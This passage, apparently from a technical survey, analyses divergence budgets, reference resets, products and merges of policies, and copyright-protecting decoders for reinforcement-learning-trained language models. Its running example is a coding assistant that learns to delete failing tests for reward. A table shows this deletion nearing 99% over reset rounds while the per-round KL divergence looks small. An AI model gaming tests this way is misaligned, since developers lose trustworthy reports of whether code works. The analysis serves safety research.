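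An ordinary quantilizer samples from a top fraction of actions, but a quantilal policy generally can't be described so simply, because not every distribution of visits is achievable. Kosoy proves that some quantilal policy depends only on the current state and that an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the model. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this policy may have to randomize and can depend on where the agent starts.

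The guarantee assumes the agent knows the transition probabilities and that harm is a sum of penalties for individual states, discounted like the reward. It covers a harmful pattern only if the state records it. If the trading program's state included the file so far, the base policy would almost never visit the state containing the hostile code, and the limit would keep the agent out of it too. But the model would then need more than 2^1,000,000 states, so an algorithm polynomial in the number of states would be useless.

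Several quantilal policies can share the work without weakening the guarantee, as long as one of them controls each trajectory from start to finish. This is an episodic mixture, so the visit frequencies average with the same weights as the trajectories:

Zm(s) = Σi wi Zi(s)

As with max-divergence, the mixture's largest ratio to Zπ0(s) therefore can't exceed the largest of the parts' ratios.

Redrawing the policy at every step can break this bound, just as it broke the max-divergence limit in the earlier example with state B. The bound still holds if the policy is redrawn with weights based on each policy's share of the discounted visits.

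### Budgets measured from the previous policy

So far, every policy has had a budget measured from the same base policy. Developers may also stack budgets, training a policy π1 within some distance of the base policy and then a policy π2 within some distance of π1. For max-divergence, the total departure is easy to limit, because the probability ratios multiply:

π2(a)/π0(a) = [π2(a)/π1(a)] × [π1(a)/π0(a)]

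The max-divergence of π2 from the base policy is therefore at most the sum of the max-divergences of the two steps. For instance, a quantilizer that samples from the top half of another quantilizer's top half, using the same ranking, samples from the top quarter of the base policy. Its cost factor is 4, the product of the two quantilizers' factors of 2.

KL divergence has no such rule, because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose one outcome has a probability of one in a billion under the base policy. The first round of training raises it to 5% and the second raises it to 50%, and both leave the relative probabilities of the other outcomes unchanged.

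| Step | Probability of the outcome | KL divergence (nats) | Max-divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10⁻⁹ to 0.05 | 0.84 | 17.7 |
| Second round | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| Whole departure | 10⁻⁹ to 0.5 | 9.7 | 20.0 |

Both rounds fit a KL budget of 0.85 nats, but the final policy is 9.7 nats from the base policy, almost six times the sum of the steps. An exact identity explains the gap:

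KL(π2 ‖ π0) = KL(π2 ‖ π1) + Σa π2(a) ln [π1(a)/π0(a)]

The last term contains the first round's log-ratio averaged over the final policy's actions, whereas the first round's KL divergence averages it over the actions of π1. The first round increased the outcome's log-probability by 17.7 nats, which added little to the average under π1 because the outcome was still rare. The second round made the outcome ten times as common, so the same increase adds ten times as much to the average under the final policy.

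The last term of the identity can't exceed the max-divergence of the first round, so the bound can be repaired by limiting the max-divergence of every round before the final one, which needs only a KL budget. The total KL divergence is then at most the sum of those limits plus the final KL budget.

If the only limit on each round is a KL budget, the total KL divergence from the base policy can exceed any fixed multiple of that budget. For example, if an outcome has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, two rounds of 0.84 nats each can raise it to 25%, for a total divergence of 57 nats.

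Splitting the training into smaller steps makes the problem worse. With a budget of 0.01 nats per round, the one-in-a-billion outcome can reach 50% in 13 rounds. The budgets add up to 0.13 nats, but the final policy's KL divergence from the original is still 9.7 nats. This happens because the KL divergence of a small change is roughly proportional to the square of its size. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps but quarters the divergence of each, so the sum shrinks toward zero as the steps get smaller. Max-divergences, by contrast, must add up to at least 20 nats along any path to the same policy.

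Stacking also weakens the guarantee for best-of-n sampling. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate its own best-of-10 responses exactly, then samples the best of 10 from the new model using the same ranking. This is equivalent to sampling the best of 100 from the original model, although each round compares only ten responses. The KL divergence is about 1.4 nats for each round and 3.6 nats between the final policy and the original model. The cost factor rises from 10 to 100, and would reach a billion after nine rounds.

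### Training that resets its reference model

Some language model training deliberately stacks KL budgets, measuring each one from a newer model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs, with a small penalty on its KL divergence from a reference model. As training went on, this penalty increasingly dominated the objective and slowed learning. When validation scores stalled or dropped, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained and reset the optimizer. After one reset, performance on coding problems recovered from a sharp drop.

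A reset makes the measured KL divergence zero again. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, describe this as "releasing the KL budget". They trained models to solve math problems and check their own answers, and noticed that the reward stopped rising when the divergence from the reference did. They explain the plateau with an inequality:

E_π[R] ≤ KL(π ‖ πref) + ln E_πref[e^R]

With a fixed reference, the last term is constant, so the reward can't keep rising unless the KL divergence does. The inequality also holds for the original model, whatever the current reference is. So if resets raise the reward above the maximum possible under some KL budget, the final policy must be further from the original model than that budget allowed, even though the divergence measured from the current reference no longer shows it.

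If every round finds the exact KL-regularized optimum for the same reward and the same β, the total departure has a simple form. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(R/β) and rescales, so after t rounds:

πt(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(tR(a)/β)

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and note that t rounds have the same optimum as one round with the penalty β/t. This optimum is also the full product of t copies of the first round's policy. If the reward changes between rounds, the rewards add up. The table shows assistant A over repeated rounds, with the reference reset after each.

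| Round | Deletes the test | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.226 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.111 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.002 | 3.17 |

A developer who looked only at the divergence within each round would see it fall steadily while the assistant learned to delete almost every failing test.

If every round uses the same reward, the departure from the base policy does have a limit. More rounds have the same effect as a smaller β, so the earlier limit of ln(1/p) still applies to both the KL divergence and the max-divergence, where p is the base policy's probability of earning the highest reward. For assistant A, deletion earns the highest reward and has a base probability of 4%, so the limit is 3.22 nats. If only a one-in-a-billion exploit earns the highest reward, the limit is 20.7 nats.

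Resetting the reference is useful because it lets a policy move far in small steps. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model learns from responses that the reference model generated in advance. It can't learn from correct responses that weren't sampled, and if the reference succeeds with probability p, getting enough correct responses takes on the order of 1/p samples. Using the updated model as the next reference makes correct responses more common, so each round can find some that the previous round would have missed. Resetting would make a rare exploit easier to find in the same way.

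Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that resets can also speed up learning. With a fixed reference, the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, and gradient training can then push the probability of the best responses almost to zero before it recovers. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round. In their analysis of a simplified class of language models, no response becomes more than e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely within a round, yet the policy approaches the highest possible reward over many rounds. This per-round limit makes training stable, but it compounds to e^(8T) over T rounds.

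It is less clear whether resets make reward exploitation worse in practice. Ackermann et al. trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Five rounds of resets at β = 0.3 should have the same optimum as a fixed reference at β = 0.06. When they compared the two on a 1-billion-parameter model, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Resets also earned more true reward at a given KL divergence from the initial model than any fixed penalty they tried. They attribute this to the long training within each round, which seems to steer the model toward regions where the reward model is more accurate. In a second experiment, on general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference at one model size and worse at two.

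Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, got worse results when they kept training the same policy. They trained a small language model for four rounds, with new preference labels and a new reward model in each. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the KL divergence from the original model compounded. The policy overfitted to its reward model in the second round and didn't recover in the next two. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust option, although it limited how much the policy could gain from further optimization. Their penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so it probably constrained each round very little, which may explain part of the difference from Ackermann et al.'s results.

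*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, recommends keeping the original reference when the aim is to stay close to the base model, and strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier rather than resetting the reference. A developer who does reset it can keep a copy of the original model and measure the divergence from that copy. This requires only samples from the current policy and their probabilities under both models. In the example where an outcome went from one in a billion to 50%, about half of the samples would have a log-ratio of 20 nats, so even a small sample would reveal the divergence.

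## Products of policies in reinforcement learning and language models

Researchers usually build products of policies to avoid retraining. Once a developer has a policy for each goal, they can try any weighting of the goals without training another policy. Experiments with these products have mostly measured their reward, which is weak evidence of how far the products move from a base policy.

### Averaging value functions

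Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward in each state, equal to α times the policy's entropy there. Up to a constant, the resulting objective is the KL-regularized objective from the first section, with a uniform base policy and α in place of β. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q(s, a) is the highest expected total of rewards and later bonuses after taking action a in state s.

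Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combined such policies by averaging their Q functions. This gives the geometric average of the policies in each state. They wanted a policy that does well on the average of the rewards.

For a single decision, the averaged Q is exactly right. Over several decisions it tends to be too high, because each Q assumes that the agent will pursue that goal alone from the next step on. For two policies and α = 1, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the optimal value Q* for the averaged reward satisfies:

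Q̄(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q̄(s, a) − C(s, a)

Here Q̄ is the averaged Q, and C is the largest discounted sum of future disagreement possible under any policy. The disagreement in each state is the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two policies. This equals 2 ln(1/Z), where Z is the normalizer of their equally weighted geometric average. A second bound limits how much value the combined policy loses compared with the optimal one, by adding up C along the combined policy's own path.

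The error is small when the policies overlap a lot. If they are deterministic and disagree, C can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. Even in good cases the bound is probably quite loose, as the paper acknowledges. The bound also limits lost value, not divergence from the base policy. With a uniform base policy over n actions, no policy can be more than ln n nats away in any state, whether or not it is a product. There is no such cap for the robots in these experiments, because they choose continuous torques.

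In simulation, one policy learned to push a cylinder to a given x-coordinate and another to a given y-coordinate. For three target points, the combined policy left the cylinder an average of 0.09 to 0.15 units away, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on those points. On a real robot arm, a policy trained to stack Lego blocks hit an obstacle in all 10 trials and stacked the blocks in 3. A policy trained to avoid the obstacle never stacked the blocks. The combined policy stacked the blocks and avoided the obstacle in all 10 trials.

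### When policies disagree later

Averaging two policies can fail badly when they agree now but will disagree later. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a grid world. In one corner, each of two tasks gives a reward of 1 in places where the other gives none. In the opposite corner, both tasks give 0.75 in the same places. The average reward is therefore only 0.5 in the first corner and 0.75 in the opposite one. But each task's policy goes to the first corner, so their geometric average does too.

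Another option is to take the larger of the two policies' values for each action. Hunt and colleagues prove that this never does worse than either policy alone, but it also missed the better corner, since neither policy goes there. Their solution subtracts a learned correction from the averaged Q. With weights b and 1 − b, the correction satisfies:

C(s, a) = −αγ E [ ln Σ π1(a′|s′)^b π2(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−C(s′, a′)/α) ]

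The expectation is over the next state s′, the sum is over the next action a′, and γ discounts the future. Without the last factor, the sum would be the normalizer Z at the next state. That factor carries disagreement from later states back to the current decision. If the two policies are optimal and C is exact, the corrected policy is optimal for the weighted reward.

The corrected policies also found the shared reward in simulations of a moving point, a robot arm, a jumping ball and a walking ant, while plain averaging mostly did not. C becomes much harder to learn with more than two tasks. A version that needs less computation learns C only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. It did almost as well as the full correction in every simulation except the moving point.

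This work predates large language models, but the same problem arose again when researchers began combining them. The problem is simpler for language models because a token completely determines the next state.

### Products by token and by response

Developers usually multiply language models one token at a time. The decoder in PoEM, the study of 20 text specialists from the section on products, runs the base model and every specialist on the same text. Hamidieh and colleagues then add each specialist's log-ratio, multiplied by a weight αk, to the base model's log-probability:

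ln π(v) = ln π0(v) + Σk αk ln [πk(v)/π0(v)] − ln z

Here v is the next token and z is the normalizer for that token. Weights that sum to one give a geometric average, and weights that all equal one give a full product. Merchant and Levy warn that if log-ratios come from small helper models that use a different answer format from the main model, the helpers' differences may not cancel and the output can become unstable.

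Multiplying the policies' probabilities and rescaling at every token gives a different result from multiplying the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling once. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives an example with two-token responses. Both policies give the first token 0 probability 3/8 and the first token 1 probability 5/8. After 0, both give each of two second tokens probability 1/2. After 1, one policy gives the two options probabilities 9/10 and 1/10, and the other gives them 1/10 and 9/10.

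| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Average by token | Average by response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first option | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0, second option | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 1, first option | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| 1, second option | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

Combining the policies token by token leaves the first token's probabilities at 3/8 for 0 and 5/8 for 1, because the policies agree about that token. When the policies are combined by whole response, each response that starts with 1 has a weight of √(0.5625 × 0.0625), or 0.1875, the same as each response that starts with 0. The policies' later disagreement therefore lowers the probability that the first token is 1 from 5/8 to 1/2.

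In general, if q is the average by token and p is the average by response, then:

p(y) = q(y) z1 z2 … zT / Z

Here z1 to zT are the token normalizers, which are smaller where the policies disagree. Kurennoy and colleagues show that, for two exact specialists, the information missing from the token-level rule is the finite-length counterpart of Hunt's correction.

The KL divergence between the two averages falls quickly as the policies become more alike. If the policies' log-ratios to a common policy shrink in proportion to δ, this divergence shrinks as δ⁴, according to a theorem in the same paper. Each policy's own KL divergence from the common policy shrinks as δ², so halving the policies' divergences from the common policy cuts the divergence between the averages to about a quarter.

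### Neither product is always safer

Multiplying policies token by token can exceed a KL budget when multiplying them over whole responses does not, and the reverse can also happen. Two versions of the example with assistants that prefer tabs and spaces show both cases. Each assistant gives the other's preferred format a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and deletion has a probability of 10⁻⁹ wherever it is an option. In one version, the assistant first chooses whether to edit or delete the file, then picks a format if it edits. In the other, it first chooses with equal probability between reporting a problem and editing, and if it edits, it then chooses between the two formats and deletion. Both assistants are within 0.7 nats of the base policy in both versions.

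| When deletion is an option | Base policy deletes | Average by token deletes | Average by response deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the format choice | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ (KL 0) | 1/3 (KL 6.3 nats) |
| With the format choice | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/6 (KL 3.1 nats) | 10⁻⁹ (KL 0.69 nats) |

In the first row, the token-level rule is safe because it does not account for the later conflict over formats. The response-level rule makes editing less likely because of that conflict, and so makes deletion, the only alternative, more likely. In the second row, the response-level rule avoids the conflict by reporting the problem. The token-level rule selects editing half the time before the conflict arises, and then deletes the file in a third of those cases.

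A developer can track the token-level product's departure as it generates text. For a geometric average with weights wi, each response's log-ratio to the base policy is:

ln [q(y)/π0(y)] = Σi wi ln [πi(y)/π0(y)] + Σt ln(1/zt)

This is the identity behind the normalizer bound, applied at every token. Averaging it over generated responses estimates the KL divergence from the base policy.

### Correcting the token-level product

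Kurennoy and colleagues study a way to move from the token-level average toward the response-level one. The decoder generates M responses token by token and records the product of the normalizers for each. It starts with the first response, considers the others in order, and switches to each with probability min(1, ρ′/ρ), where ρ′ is the product for the new response and ρ is the product for the current one. This is a Metropolis–Hastings procedure, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. In the example with two tokens, one such step reduces the probability of starting with 1 from 5/8 to 17/32, and further steps bring it closer to 1/2.

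A simpler alternative, importance resampling, picks one of the M responses with probability proportional to ρ. The paper's main theorem is that, for every M, Metropolis–Hastings gets at least as close to the response-level average as importance resampling does, whether closeness is measured by KL divergence or by any other measure in a broad family.

Both procedures return one of M candidates, so, as with best-of-n sampling, no response can become more than M times as likely as under the token-level decoder. With M = 17, the incomplete correction from Metropolis–Hastings deletes the file in the first version above with a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, whereas a complete correction would delete it a third of the time. In the second version, it reduces the probability from 1/6 to about one in 400,000, which is nearly as good as a complete correction.

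Neither procedure can return a response that the decoder never generated. This same limit makes complete correction impractical for long responses. Kurennoy and colleagues show that the number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with length.

They tested the correction on two pairs of specialists trained from Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google language model. One pair favored accuracy and brevity on grade-school math problems, and the other favored helpfulness and harmlessness in conversations. All the specialists were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on paired better and worse responses.

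They could calculate the divergences exactly for continuations of at most four tokens from a restricted vocabulary. Halfway through math answers, with equal weights, the token-level average was only 0.0013 nats from the response-level average. With two candidates, Metropolis–Hastings removed 96.8% of this gap and resampling removed 76.0%. The gap was much larger over complete answers, but they could only bound it from below, at 0.74, 1.64 and 1.33 nats for accuracy weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For conversations, the lower bounds were between 0.06 and 0.28 nats.

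The effect on rewards was mixed. With 17 candidates, math accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and answers became 16 to 42 tokens shorter. A majority vote among the same candidates was even more accurate, but its answers were longer. In conversations, harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell, and the weighted total fell at two of the three weightings. So getting closer to the intended product didn't reliably increase the combined reward. This can happen even with perfect specialists, because the product maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, not reward alone.

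All of these divergences are between a decoder and the response-level average. The main results don't include a KL divergence from the reference model, so they don't show whether either average stayed within its specialists' budgets.

### Predicting the outcome of training

Hamidieh and colleagues ask whether a product of specialist policies can predict the policy that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones and every specialist is an exact optimum with the same base policy and β, the response-level product is that policy. Real training satisfies these conditions only roughly, so they trained a target policy for each combined reward and compared it with the product.

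Most of the specialists started from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The 20 text specialists described earlier were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own responses to a prompt. A second set was trained for the same properties with DPO, using fixed responses. Two more sets were trained against reward models with PPO, another reinforcement learning method.

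The table gives the median reward error and median relative KL when the product uses the true reward weights. Reward error is 0 if the product matches the target's gain in reward over the base model and 1 if it is as far off as the base model. Relative KL is KL(target ‖ product) divided by KL(target ‖ base), so a value below 1 means the product is closer to the target than the base model is.

| Specialists | Combined rewards | Reward error | Relative KL | Product closer than base |
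|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text properties, GRPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| 20 text properties, DPO | 32 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| 4 reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The first two rows have nearly the same reward error but very different divergences. The products of DPO specialists earned about the right reward, but their distributions were usually no closer to the target than the base model's.

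On the GRPO set, two baselines did about as well as the product: using only the specialist with the largest weight, and a second training run with a different random seed. Across nine combined rewards, the second run had the same median reward error as the product and was closer to the target on six. The product's advantage was clearer when two goals conflicted. On competition math, with one specialist for correctness and one for length, the product came within 1.3 percentage points of the target's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. The best single specialist was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

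In a test on tool calling, the combined reward was correctness plus w times a reward for short reasoning, with w as high as 4, so the exponents added up to more than one, and as much as 5. At the two largest values of w, the product's reasoning was shorter than the target's, and its relative KL grew with w. Dividing the exponents by their sum and then applying a moderate scaling factor brought the product, at every w, closer to the target than either specialist was, but the adjusted product recovered less of the reward as w grew.

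For the text properties, by contrast, a plain geometric average stayed too close to the base model, because the specialists' log-ratios were only weakly correlated and partly canceled. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore scaled the combined log-ratio until its typical size on the base model's responses matched the specialists'. In three of their examples, the scaling factor was 1.29 for two specialists, 1.63 for four and 2.00 for eight.

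They do not report any combined policy's KL divergence from the base model, but these factors allow a rough estimate, using the earlier approximation for small log-ratios. Before scaling, the geometric averages would have about 60%, 38% and 25% of their specialists' average KL divergence, and after scaling about 100%. So the scaling rule roughly keeps the combined policy within a KL budget that its specialists share, at least on ordinary responses. As in the earlier disaster example, the estimate could miss a rare response that several specialists make more likely, and they did not test whether products predict rare failures.

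The same three examples also allow a direct comparison of token-level and response-level products. The second row for each number of specialists uses the scaling factor.

| Specialists | Strength | KL between the products (nats) | Relative KL, by token | Relative KL, by response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
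| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Responses were at most 96 tokens long. The token-level and response-level products differed more with more specialists and greater strength, but their average rewards differed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. The response-level product was further from the trained target in all six cases, even though it is the better choice in theory. Correcting the token-level product would have made its predictions of the target worse, perhaps because the specialists were not exact optima.

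Predictions were less reliable for rewards that are not combinations of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues use a coverage score, which measures how well the specialists' log-ratios explain the new reward on sample responses. Three of the 23 predictions with good coverage, and 15 of the 27 with poor coverage, recovered less than half of the target's reward gain and also ended up no closer to the target than the base model was.

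### Decoding with bounded rewards

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on KL divergence from the base model for a related kind of decoder, which uses a reward model instead of specialists. At each token, the decoder multiplies the base probability by exp(Q/β) and rescales, where Q is an estimate of the response's final reward. If Q is always between 0 and B and responses have at most T tokens, the KL divergence is at most TB/β.

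Since Q is never negative, the normalizer at each token is at least 1, so dividing by it cannot raise any probability. Each token's log-ratio is therefore at most B/β. A response has at most T tokens, so its log-ratio is at most TB/β. This holds for every response, so TB/β also bounds the max-divergence.

The factor T matters a lot, although the paper includes it only in the appendix. An exact KL-regularized optimum for whole responses, with a reward between 0 and B, has a max-divergence of at most B/β at any length. The decoder can exceed this bound because it may count the same final reward again at every token.

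For KL divergence, the earlier bound for log-ratios with a limited range is often tighter. Each token's log-ratios vary by at most B/β, so the total KL divergence over T tokens is at most T(B/β)²/8. With B/β = 0.1 and 500 tokens, this bound is 0.63 nats instead of 50.

Both limits still hold for a token-level geometric average of several of these decoders if they share a base model and β. Averaging their log-ratios averages their Q values, and the average stays between 0 and B. In a full product of k decoders, the Q values add, which multiplies the first limit by k and the second by k².

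Wang and colleagues also find the best bounded reward for a user whose true utility is known. It gives B to every response above some utility threshold and 0 to every response below it. The exact optimal policy for this reward is a mixture of the base policy and a quantilizer, because the probabilities of all responses above the threshold grow by the same factor and the rest keep their base proportions.

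### Averaging parameters

Many developers merge models by averaging their parameters, which avoids running several models at once. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) uses an approximation that connects parameter averaging to products. If the parameter changes are small, a model's logits (its token scores before rescaling) change roughly in proportion to them. Averaging the parameters of several specialists then approximately averages their logits, which gives the token-level geometric average. Adding all their parameter changes gives the full product. So parameter averaging should have the same weaknesses as the token-level geometric average, as long as the approximation holds.

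Most available measurements of merged models are of performance. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) compares specialists trained by reinforcement learning with specialists trained to imitate examples. It merges them with TIES, which drops small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts before combining the rest. After merging, the imitation-trained models' performance on instruction following fell by between 17.7% and 35.6%, while the change for the models trained by reinforcement learning ranged from a 4.6% loss to a 0.4% gain. This suggests that specialists trained by reinforcement learning interfere less with each other, but retained performance does not measure KL divergence from the base model.

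*Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* chooses merging weights that make the KL divergence from each specialist to the merged model small on that specialist's own data. If the merged model could represent any distribution, the best choice for a prompt shared by several specialists would be a mixture of them, by the same algebra as the mixture identity. That mixture would stay within any KL budget that all the specialists meet. A real merged model has only a few adjustable weights, so it may be far from the mixture.

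## Combination rules that keep a bound by design

A product of policies can exceed a KL budget that each policy meets on its own. A developer can repair the product afterward or use a combination rule that limits the combined policy from the start. The repairs are simple, but a product that meets a KL budget can still be dangerous. The strictest rules limit the probability of every output by sometimes returning nothing.

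### Weakening the product or re-solving for the combined reward

One fix is to lower the product's strength until it meets the budget. The full product of the two coding assistants is 1.08 nats from the base policy. At a strength of 0.60, it is 0.305 nats away, the same as each assistant alone.

The weakened product still deletes the failing test 24% of the time, compared with 16% for each assistant. Both assistants favor deletion, so the product raises its probability more than that of any other action. Weakening helps even less when the assistants conflict. If the tabs and spaces assistants each give the other's format a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, their product, weakened to 0.7 nats, deletes the file 4% of the time, compared with one in a billion for the base policy. If those probabilities are exactly zero, the product exceeds the budget at any strength above zero.

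The other repair is to train a new policy to maximize R1 + R2 under one total KL budget. For a single decision, this gives the same policy as weakening the product if both parts are exact KL-regularized optima with the same β. Both methods then choose among policies proportional to π0 exp(t(R1 + R2)/β), and the budget determines t. So no policy within 0.305 nats of the base policy earns a higher total reward than the weakened product.

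The two repairs differ when the parts are imperfect or when one decision affects the next. A product built token by token doesn't account for later disagreements between the parts, while training on the summed reward does. But that training must be repeated for every weighting of the goals, which the product was meant to avoid. It also requires the reward functions, and a developer who downloads someone else's specialist may have only its parameters.

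Re-solving lets the developer choose a stricter kind of limit. Both assistants have a max-divergence of ln 4, and the best policy for the total reward under that limit is a quantilizer with q = ¼.

| Combined policy | Deletes the test | Expected total reward | KL (nats) | Max-divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 16% | 2.16 | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Full product | 52% | 3.87 | 1.08 | 2.56 |
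| Full product, weakened | 24% | 2.48 | 0.31 | 1.77 |
| Quantilizer for the total reward | 16% | 2.64 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The quantilizer earns more than the weakened product and deletes the test less often, although its KL divergence is more than twice as large.

### Dividing one budget among tokens

He and colleagues weaken a language model in this way at every token. Their method, Anchored Decoding, samples each token v from a geometric average of a safe model and a more capable but riskier one:

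π(v) = p_safe(v)^(λ/(1+λ)) p_risky(v)^(1/(1+λ)) / Z

At λ = 0 the combination is the risky model, and raising λ moves it toward the safe one. The decoder uses the smallest λ that meets the token's KL budget. The proof doesn't depend on where the risky model came from, so it could be a token-level product of several specialists, with the base policy as the safe model. Every token must have positive probability under both models.

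He and colleagues tried allowances from 0.1 to 20 nats per token on texts of up to 200 tokens, so the total budget ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. The reduction for prompts that look memorized, called the "prefix debt", is the average of the five largest positive log-ratios between the two models on the prompt's own tokens. With an allowance of 1 nat per token and a debt of 6 nats, for example, the first six tokens come from the safe model alone. He and colleagues added the debt because copying tends to begin early in a response.

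Their schedule, which carries unused allowances forward, gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than a fixed limit per token. It also gave a better trade-off than following the risky model until it had used up the whole budget and then switching to the safe one.

In one test, the safe model was TinyComma 1.8B, trained only on openly licensed text, and the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B. Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in measured copying between the two models, the best scored 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 0.09 and 3.0 for the safe model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model.

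The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a novel a probability of 5%, which is about 3 nats. With an allowance of 3 nats per token, the decoder can reproduce the novel with certainty, and six of the eleven allowances in the experiments were at least that large. At those settings, most of the measured protection must come from how the two models happen to differ. He et al. also derived a version that limits max-divergence, which would rule out large increases in a passage's probability if the total budget were small. This version had a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

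### Near access-freeness

Anchored Decoding takes its definition of safety from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. A model trained without a work never had access to it, so Vyas and colleagues use such a model as the reference for that work. They call a model near access-free if, for every protected work, its divergence from the work's reference is within a fixed limit. The reference can differ between works, so the model may have to stay close to several at once.

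Their construction needs only two references. It splits the training data in half and trains a model on each half. If every protected work appears only once in the data, at least one of the two models, q1 and q2, has never seen it. The combined model is proportional to the smaller of their two probabilities:

p(y) = min{q1(y), q2(y)} / Z

The minimum is never larger than q1(y) or q2(y), so p(y) is at most 1/Z times either one, and the combined model's max-divergence from each model is at most ln(1/Z). Z is the overlap between the two models, which equals one minus their total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences between their probabilities).

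For example, suppose each of two models recites a different memorized work half the time and otherwise samples from the same distribution of harmless outputs. Neither model recites the other's work, so the minimum of their probabilities is zero for both works. Only the harmless outputs remain, and their minimums sum to Z = ½. Rescaling makes each harmless output twice as likely as under either model, so the bound holds with equality.

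Vyas and colleagues also prove that the equally weighted geometric average has a KL divergence from each model of at most 2 ln(1/Z), where Z is now the normalizer of that average.

If q1 and q2 both have a max-divergence of at most D from a shared base policy, the minimum rule produces a policy whose max-divergence from the base is at most D + ln(1/Z). This bound has the same form as the normalizer bound for geometric averages and fails in the same way when overlap is small. The minimum rule removes behavior that only one model learned, but it can amplify behavior that both learned. For the two coding assistants, the minimums are 0.24, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.16, so Z = 0.64. The combined policy therefore deletes the test 0.16/0.64 = 25% of the time, more often than either assistant does.

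Sampling whole responses from the rescaled minimum can be hard, so Vyas and colleagues propose a version that only samples from one model and computes the responses' probabilities under the others. It draws a response from any model, such as one trained on all the data, and redraws until the log-ratio to each safe model is at most a chosen threshold. If it accepts a share ν of responses, the max-divergence from each safe model is at most the threshold plus ln(1/ν). Setting the threshold at the median log-ratio makes ν equal to ½, which adds only 0.69 nats to the threshold. *CPR Retrieval Augmented Generation for Copyright Protection* (2024) avoids repeated draws for image models by merging a safe and a private model during generation.

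### How loose the bound is in practice

In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) measured the minimum rule's bound on language models fine-tuned on small datasets. At the 99th percentile of prompts, the bound was 11.6 nats for a single token, which allows some token to be about 100,000 times as likely under the combined model as under one of the models it combines.

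They trace this to memorization. Suppose one model gives a memorized token a probability of 0.91 and nine others 0.01 each, while the other model gives all ten 0.1. The minimums add to only 0.19, so rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the memorized token from 0.1 to 0.53. Their alternative first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean over the vocabulary, then takes the minimum and rescales. This gives the memorized token only 0.15.

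Segal and colleagues add a step that uses the shared base model. For each fine-tuned model, they keep the changes to the ten tokens that contribute most to its departure from the base model and reset the rest to the base model's proportions. In one test, they fine-tuned models on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers and then tried to extract the numbers. They recovered 73% of the full IDs from an unprotected model, 15% under the minimum rule, and less than 0.1% when they added this step to the minimum rule. On three other datasets, next-token accuracy did not fall.

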